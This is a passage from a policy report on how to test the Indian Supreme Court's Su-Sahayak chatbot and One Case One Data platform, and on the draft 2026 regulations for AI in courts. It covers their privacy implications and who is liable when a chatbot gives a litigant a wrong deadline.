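Testers should mark each answer as correct, incomplete, wrong or no answer, and write down the marking rules before they begin. "No record found" is correct if there is no such case, but wrong if the case is pending, because it gives the user false information. An answer that gives the Bench and the stage of a case but omits the latest order date is incomplete. "No answer" covers error messages and menus with no suitable option.

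Accuracy should be measured as a percentage of all the questions asked, including those the chatbot doesn't answer. Suppose a chatbot answers 180 out of 200 questions and gets 171 right. Its operator could advertise 95 per cent accuracy by leaving out the unanswered questions, but users got a correct answer only 85.5 per cent of the time.

Testers should count serious errors separately, because an average score doesn't distinguish them from minor ones. A chatbot that gives ten incomplete explanations of RTI requests gets the same score as one that gives ten litigants the wrong hearing date.

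Testers should type each question into the "Ask" box several times on different days, then reword it. They might write "High Court lost, Supreme Court how many days", or use Hindi in Roman letters, as many people do on their phones, such as "mera case kab hai" ("when is my case?"). Two lawyers should mark the answers separately, and a third should settle disagreements.

Watching people use the chatbot is also useful, because a tester who knows what a diary number is will avoid mistakes that litigants make. The State of Indiana's *Ask Indiana Prompt User Test Analysis* (2026) describes a test of this kind with 20 residents, all of whom used desktop computers and had average or advanced web skills. An Indian test should include people with cheap phones and people who rarely use the web. A tester could give each participant a paper order and ask them to find the latest order in the same case.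 If 16 out of 20 succeeded, the true success rate could be from about 58 to 92 per cent, but the four who failed would probably show the developers what to fix.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose the chatbot answers 190 of 200 questions correctly. The score is 95 per cent, but another 200 questions would probably give a slightly different one. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit the result. With p as the score, n as the number of questions, and z as 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, it is:

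(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.95 and n is 200, so the range is (0.9596 ± 0.0317) ÷ 1.0192, or about 91 to 97 per cent. This would not support a claim that the chatbot is "at least 95 per cent accurate". For a single button with 38 correct answers out of 40, the range widens to about 83 to 99 per cent, so small differences between buttons would be weak evidence that one is more accurate than another.

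Serious errors are harder to rule out. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none in 200 answers is (1 − r)²⁰⁰, which is still about 5 per cent when r is 1.5 per cent. A test that finds no serious errors in 200 answers is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1.5 per cent, or 150 serious errors in 10,000 queries. When a test finds none, dividing three by the number of answers gives the approximate upper limit on the true rate, with 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 answers without a serious error.

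Testing 3,000 searches by case number is realistic because, with the Court's permission, a program could run them and compare each result with the official record. A lawyer would have to mark the answers to typed questions about procedure, and Alaska shortened its list because of that work.

The arithmetic also works only if each answer is separate evidence. If one case record is wrong, searching for that case in five ways produces five wrong answers from a single fault. Likewise, 40 FAQ questions that lead to six stored texts test only six texts. A lawyer can read all six, so that part of the chatbot needs no sampling.

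### A test of the linked records

To test whether One Case One Data has linked the right cases, testers would draw a random sample of petitions filed since 11 May 2026, when the Registry announced automatic retrieval, and trace each petition's earlier cases by hand before looking at the software's results. For the invented petition of Ganesh Kale, they would work back from the High Court judgment to Kamala Shinde's original suit.

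They can then compare their chain with the software's. A link is missing if the software found no earlier case where one exists, and false if it found the wrong one. Suppose 300 petitions have 750 real links between them. The software makes 700 links, 14 of them false, and leaves 50 blank. The missing-link rate is 50 out of 750, or 6.7 per cent, and the false-link rate is 14 out of 700, or 2 per cent. Testers should report both rates because the developers can reduce one by letting the other rise. If the software accepts only perfect matches, it will make fewer false links but leave more blanks.

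Testers should also report how many petitions have a fully correct chain, since a longer chain has more links that could be wrong. If 15 of the 300 petitions had at least one error, the Wilson interval for the share with errors would be about 3 to 8 per cent. That is precise enough for the country as a whole but not for each High Court. A court that sends 1 per cent of the petitions would contribute only about three to the sample, so a fair comparison requires extra cases from the smaller courts. Testers should also sample joint judgments, transferred cases and old paper files separately, since these are the most likely to have errors.

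Delay is the time between a change in the lower court's record and its appearance in the Supreme Court's. To measure it, testers could pick entries that a High Court corrected after the Registry had fetched them, and check whether and when each correction appeared in the Supreme Court's record. This would also show whether the Supreme Court's software updates a record after first copying it.

### Whether the tools save time

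The Registry said automatic retrieval was meant to eliminate typing errors. Testers could check this by taking 300 petitions from before the launch and 300 from after it, and counting how many records disagree with the judgment under challenge on the case number, date or parties. A fall from 15 faulty records to three would be hard to attribute to chance, but a fall to nine could easily be luck and would call for a larger sample.

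The Registry could also record how many minutes its staff spend entering and checking the details of each petition, and how many days pass between filing and registration. To test the chatbot, the Registry could count help-desk calls about hearing dates and copies of orders.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead because filings rise, staff move and the Court works at reduced capacity over the summer. IANS reports that both filings and disposals have nearly tripled since 2014, a trend that began long before either tool existed. Comparing connected High Courts with unconnected ones would be better. In an invented example, the time per petition falls from 30 minutes to 20 in connected courts and from 30 to 26 in the rest. Because the rest saved four minutes anyway, the connection probably accounts for about six of the ten minutes saved in connected courts.

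Even this comparison favours the tool if the best-run courts connect first. The Court could avoid this by connecting the courts that are ready in random order, but it would have to decide to do so before they are all connected.

Outsiders can do much of the chatbot test from the public website. A class of law students could probably get through 200 questions in a few weeks. Testing the linked records requires the Court's help, because only the Court can show testers what its software has fetched. PTI's *SC junks plea seeking public access* (2026) reports that on 15 July 2026 a bench led by the Chief Justice cited security in rejecting Sunil Ahya's petition for public access to study the open-source software in the Court's case-management system. The judges added that suggestions for improving the Registry were always welcome. The Court might be more willing to allow a link test, since it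 requires only a sample of linked records and permission to compare them with the files, not the source code.

The Court could also run the test with its own staff. LiveLaw's *Gujarat High Court Establishes Statistical And Data Analysis Unit* (July 2026) reported that the Gujarat court had set up a permanent in-house unit for data-driven administration. A similar unit at the Supreme Court could draw the samples and publish the error rates without giving outsiders access to case files.

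## Rules on AI use, personal data and responsibility for errors

When the Supreme Court launched its two tools in May 2026, India had no national rules for AI in courts. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* lists the chatbot among several AI tools that the Court was already using without an overarching framework. General laws such as the Information Technology Act, 2000, applied, and some High Courts had their own policies. Kerala's July 2025 policy covered only the state's district judiciary.

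The Court's AI Committee, headed by Justice P.S. Narasimha, published a draft on 3 June, about three weeks after the launch. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would apply to every court and tribunal in the country. The committee extended the deadline for comments from 20 June to 15 July. The Draft Regulations become binding in the Supreme Court only when the Chief Justice of India announces a date in the Official Gazette, and each High Court's Chief Justice sets the date for that court and those below it. The Hindi newspaper Jagran still described them as draft rules on 24 November, and the Chief Justice of India appears not to have announced a date by early December.

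### The White Paper and the invented precedents

The draft grew out of a White Paper on AI and the judiciary that the Court's Centre for Research and Planning issued in November 2025. According to National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026), the White Paper accepted AI for administration, translation and legal research, under human supervision, but not as a replacement for a judge's decision. The committee has now tried to turn that guidance into enforceable rules.

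In Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao, a trial court relied on precedents that an AI tool had made up, according to Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts*. The Jodhpur researchers count four fake judgments in the order, which came from Andhra Pradesh. They name Justice Narasimha as one of the two Supreme Court judges who took up the matter in early 2026. In July, the Court found six invented judgments in an order of the National Company Law Tribunal, according to Supreme Court Observer. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R note in *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations* that the Court has since held that a decision based on hallucinated material is "no decision at all".

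Invented precedents are mainly a danger when lawyers and judges use generative tools. A language model can produce a plausible but false citation, which a lawyer may copy into a petition or a judge into a binding order. A status lookup returns a stored record, so it doesn't invent citations. Su-Sahayak's "Ask" box would carry the greater risk only if it uses a generative model and people ask it about case law. The Jodhpur researchers want the final rules to restrict court chatbots to procedural information, administrative queries and help finding services, which would rule out questions about case law.

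### Whether the tools count as AI

The Draft Regulations cover administrative work as well as judging. Regulation 3(1)(b) lists filing, registration, cause lists, record-keeping and certified copies as administrative functions. These include most of what the two tools do, though it is less clear that the tools are AI.

Regulation 3(1)(m) defines AI as a system that "infers, learns, and generates" outputs such as predictions, using data and with some degree of autonomy. The definition excludes general-purpose software and digital tools unless they contain AI or depend on it. Read literally, it does not cover a menu that sends a diary number to a database, because the menu neither infers nor learns. It probably covers an intent classifier, which learns from labelled examples and predicts what a user wants, and it certainly covers a generative chatbot. Su-Sahayak's status under the definition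 therefore depends on how its "Ask" box works, and the Court has published less about that box than about any other part of the chatbot. If the box uses a classifier or a language model, the whole chatbot probably counts as software that contains AI.

Regulation 19(1)(f) makes this less clear by listing "guided chatbots" among the permitted uses of AI. The regulation allows courts to use AI systems for this purpose but doesn't make a simple menu an AI system, though the committee may have assumed that all such chatbots are AI. The Court would still find it awkward to exempt a chatbot described as "AI powered" on the cover of its manual.

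Two universities want to change the definition in opposite directions. In *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a submission from Jawaharlal Nehru University, Mishra, Narain and colleagues propose deleting the exclusion because nearly all digital tools now contain some AI. The Jodhpur researchers would separate systems that learn from those that follow fixed rules, so that the regulations do not accidentally cover ordinary software. The regulations would then probably not cover a menu-only chatbot.

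One Case One Data, as the Registry has described it, finds a record by its CNR number and copies it. That is ordinary software, unless its developers have added a model that matches names or case types. Oddly, this means a chatbot that gives people the Court's holiday dates might need a yearly audit, while software that attaches a lower court's record to a petition would not.

### What the draft would require

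The table assumes that both tools count as AI.

| Subject | Su-Sahayak | One Case One Data |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses (regulation 19) | Allowed as a guided chatbot, with human oversight | Allowed as filing assistance and record management |
| Prohibited uses (regulation 20) | A problem only if the system is opaque and its answers may materially affect someone's rights | The same |
| Fast-track approval (regulation 34) | Not available for name searches, which involve parties' personal data | Not available, for the same reason |
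| Telling the parties (regulation 43) | Unclear, because the chatbot assists the litigant and not the court | Required if the tool materially assists case management in a way that may affect the proceedings |
| Audit (regulation 38) | At least once a year, by the court system itself | The same |
| Complaints to a court (regulation 52) | Only about harm from a prohibited use | The same |

Most of the prohibitions concern judging. AI may not decide a case on its own, estimate whether an accused person will abscond, or predict how a party will behave, and neither tool is meant to do any of this. A ban on training AI with personal data without approval is more relevant to them. For example, the National Informatics Centre (NIC) would need approval before using litigants' typed questions to improve the chatbot if those questions contained names.

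A new system would need written approval, based on an assessment of its design, training data, risk of error and procedures for redress. An Apex Body of judges, officials and outside experts has the power to approve the Supreme Court's tools. But regulation 33 also gives the Court's AI Committee the power to approve systems, and the draft does not explain how the two would divide the work.

Under regulation 41, a secretariat of court officers and experts would have a year to review systems already in use, and Su-Sahayak could keep running in the meantime. If the rules took effect on 1 January 2027, the review might not be complete until the end of that year. The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA) wants the Court to audit Su-Sahayak and its other existing tools before the rules take effect, according to Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement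 for lawyers*. Mishra and colleagues add that the secretariat's review would check only whether a tool complies with the rules, not whether it has achieved anything.

Regulation 8(3) could weaken the checks on linked records. Staff must normally verify an AI tool's output, but they may skip this for an administrative tool that the secretariat has certified as reliable. The secretariat could reasonably certify software that copies accurately, but the certificate would not show that the lower court's data is correct, and staff who stopped checking would miss the errors in that data.

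Each court would also keep a register of its AI systems, listing their purpose, supplier, assessments, audits and recorded errors. If the public could read it, the register would resolve many of the open questions about Su-Sahayak. However, Regulation 37 makes publication on the court's website "subject to data protection, confidentiality and cyber security", so the Court could withhold much of it. The draft requires only High Courts to plan for system failures, and its rules on annual transparency reports and complaint procedures do not cover the Supreme Court either. The Apex Body would still publish an annual report on AI in courts nationally.

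### What a name search exposes

Anyone who types a person's name into Su-Sahayak may learn that the person has a case before the Supreme Court, which judges have it and when they last made an order. One more click opens the order, which may describe a divorce, an illness, a debt or a criminal charge. A landlord could use this to check a prospective tenant, or an employer to check an applicant, and a common name could lead either of them to the wrong person's case. A search by diary number exposes much less because the user must already know about the case.

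The Court's website has long allowed the same search, so the chatbot adds more convenience than new exposure. Linked records would increase exposure more. Finding a person's full litigation history currently requires searching court by court, but One Case One Data could show a taluka suit, two appeals and a police report on one screen.

Section 17 of India's main privacy statute, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, exempts a court from most duties under the Act when it needs personal data to perform a judicial function. The court need not obtain consent, erase data on request or tell people about a breach. It must still take reasonable security precautions, which under the Act's rules include access controls and logs kept for a year. The exemption plainly covers deciding a petition, but it may not cover answering a stranger's search for a party's name, since judges can decide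 cases without a chatbot. The Act also does not apply to personal data that someone has a legal duty to publish, which may include some court records.

Most of these provisions are not yet in force. The government issued the rules in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months, until May 2027, to meet the main obligations.

Regulation 47 of the draft would require AI systems in courts to comply with the Act. This may add little, because a court that relies on one of the Act's exemptions is still complying with it. Regulation 48 would go further by prohibiting courts from transferring sensitive judicial data to an outside system without written authorisation. Such data includes identifying details of parties and witnesses that could cause harm if disclosed. The definition of an outside system might be broad enough to include NIC's own servers, for which the Jodhpur researchers want an exception.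 It is unclear whether regulation 48 would cover One Case One Data if the platform is not AI, because the transfer rule does not mention AI but the regulations as a whole apply only to its use.

SFLC.in, a digital rights organisation, calls the safeguards for such data inadequate in its *Comments on the draft ‘Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence’* (2026). Mishra and colleagues see a more fundamental problem in the judiciary's lack of a comprehensive public policy on how it collects, keeps, shares and reuses data. They argue that it should adopt one before or together with the AI rules. This timing matters for One Case One Data because most of the hard questions it raises are about who may see a record, regardless of which software retrieves it.

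### Access for government departments

The Chief Justice promised government departments access to the linked records. The government is one of the most frequent litigants in Indian courts, so many of those records would concern its opponents.

Suppose a farmer is fighting a highways department over the price of his land. If the department could search linked records by name, it might find that a bank is suing him in a taluka court and conclude that he will accept a low offer. Much of that information may already be public, but the department would get it in seconds, and the farmer would not have comparable information about the department. The privacy statute might not help him, since section 17 also exempts processing that is necessary to enforce a legal claim.

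It is also unclear whether the Draft Regulations would stop a department from running its own AI on the records. They ban profiling parties "in any Court process", but a department preparing its negotiating position is arguably outside any such process. On 13 August 2026 the Court declined to hear a petition seeking safeguards for AI use by the central and state governments, and asked the central government to consider the petitioner's proposals, according to *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use* (Shrivastava, 2026).

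There is a good case for giving government departments some access. An order to restore a widow's pension does not help her until the officer who pays the pension has seen the order. The Court already sends bail orders to prisons electronically so that prisoners do not stay locked up waiting for paper copies to arrive. Departments also miss their own deadlines, and judges often criticise them for it. With quicker access to judgments, they would have fewer excuses for late appeals and could notice when two offices were taking opposite positions in similar cases.

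None of these benefits requires a department to see an opponent's other lawsuits. The Court could limit each department to cases in which it is a party or has an order to carry out. It could also log every search and give the other side the same view. It has not announced any of these measures.

### A deadline missed after a wrong answer

Rekha Solanki, another invented litigant, loses her case in a High Court on 17 June 2026. On 1 September she types a question into the chatbot's "Ask" box and reads that she has 120 days to petition the Supreme Court. The legal limit is 90 days, which ends on 15 September. She files on 5 October, ten days before the deadline the chatbot gave her but 20 days after the legal one.

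The chatbot disclaimer on the Court's website tells users not to rely on the chatbot in making decisions, and it excludes liability. If a litigant filed late because she relied on the chatbot, the other side would cite the disclaimer against her, but the judges could still excuse the delay.

Solanki's best hope is Section 5 of the Limitation Act, 1963, which allows a court to accept a late appeal or application if there was "sufficient cause" for the delay. She would apply under it when she files her petition, explain each stage of the delay in a sworn statement and attach a dated screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The section specifically mentions litigants whom a High Court's order, practice or judgment has misled about the time limit. A chatbot's answer is none of these, but the reasoning is similar.

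The Supreme Court's decision in Jang Singh v. Brij Lal (1963) also supports Solanki. A litigant had asked a court how much he had to deposit, and the court's error left him one rupee short. The judges held that a court that supplies such information must get it right and shares responsibility if it does not, and they saved his claim. Solanki could argue that a court has the same duty when it answers through a chatbot. The other side would reply that Jang Singh had no disclaimer to read and that the 90-day limit is easy to look up. The judges can excuse a late filing at their discretion, and a 20-day delay with an honest explanation is among the easier cases. Without a screenshot, she would struggle to prove what the chatbot told her, since nobody has said whether it keeps its conversations. Even if the judges excuse the delay, they may refuse to hear her appeal.

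If the Draft Regulations were in force and the chatbot counted as AI, the wrong answer would probably be an "AI Incident", a term that includes erroneous outputs that harm someone or infringe a right. The officer in charge of the chatbot would have to report it immediately, and the secretariat would have to record it and act on it. This might protect later litigants from the same error, but it would not extend Solanki's deadline.

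Her own complaint under regulation 52 could fail because the regulation covers only prohibited uses, and explaining procedure is a permitted use. She could try to argue that the chatbot is an opaque system affecting her rights, and therefore prohibited, because nobody can explain why it told her 120 days. The Apex Body could also hear her grievance under regulation 23, which is not limited to prohibited uses, but it could only recommend action. Regulation 53 preserves her right to sue under other laws. To win compensation for negligence, she would probably have to overcome the disclaimer and then show that she had lost something of value, though nobody knows whether the judges would have taken her case.

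The draft assigns responsibility most clearly when an official uses AI to make a decision, because regulation 8 holds that official accountable. Su-Sahayak answers the public with no official in between. The Court would have to document who is accountable for running the chatbot, but the draft does not make that person answerable to Solanki.

The Chartered Accountants Association, Surat (2026), whose members represent taxpayers before tribunals, foresaw this kind of harm. Its example is a program that checks filings for defects and rejects one on the last day of the limitation period. The association wants regulation 52 to cover every AI Incident, with a time limit for deciding complaints. National Law University, Jodhpur would instead extend the regulation to harm from any breach of the regulations. The accountants' version would help Solanki more, since a chatbot can give a wrong answer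 without anyone having broken a rule. The university also suggests that a higher court should hear complaints about a court's own AI, but this could not apply to the Supreme Court, which has no court above it.

A wrong record from One Case One Data would be easier to correct. If the software fetched the wrong judgment date and made a petition look late, the litigant could produce a certified copy of the judgment. But if the platform is not AI, the draft would not require anyone to log the error or look for similar ones.

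### Criticisms and replies

The AI Committee does not appear to have published a response to the comments, so most available replies come from the draft and its supporters.

The most basic objection, as Mishra and colleagues point out, is that the draft does not name the legal power behind it. Under Article 145 of the Constitution, the Supreme Court can make its own procedural rules with the President's approval, but High Courts have separate powers over themselves and the courts below them. The draft partly addresses this by letting each High Court's Chief Justice decide when the rules take effect. This respects the High Courts' independence but could leave one chain of linked records under different rules at different levels of court. Jodhpur's researchers propose a 24-month deadline for every High Court, while Mishra and colleagues prefer a model text that each court could adopt under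 its own powers.

Critics also dislike regulations 16 and 17, which create a presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption and prioritise "innovation over restraint". An official would have to give written reasons for refusing an AI tool but not for adopting one. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R, writing for the Alternative Law Forum, argue that this puts the burden of justification on the wrong side, because nobody has shown that AI improves justice in Indian courts. The Surat accountants admire the same provisions and want a 90-day limit on approvals so that committees do not stifle them. Under the draft, innovation must also respect its other principles, including fairness and privacy. The presumption seems harmless for an FAQ menu but is harder to defend for a system that could attach the wrong history to someone's case.

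The audit rule has little support. Regulation 38 requires in-house audits and forbids courts from giving source code or data to outsiders for an audit elsewhere. The accountants say no organisation should audit itself, and suggest that vetted outsiders work on the Court's premises without removing any code or data. The Jodhpur researchers would let outside auditors test how a system behaves while restricting access to its code. Either proposal would address the security concern. Mishra and colleagues add that some of the bodies supervising AI would also develop it.

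Lawyers have objected most to regulation 43, which would require them to declare any use of AI in preparing a document. SCAORA calls this unjustified, because advocates are already responsible for everything they file, and proposes having them certify that they personally checked their citations. The accountants would keep the declaration only where AI wrote the substance of a filing. As drafted, the rule could arguably apply to a litigant who asked Su-Sahayak how to fill in a form. The committee published the draft without the two annexures that contain the forms, so readers cannot tell how burdensome the declaration would be.
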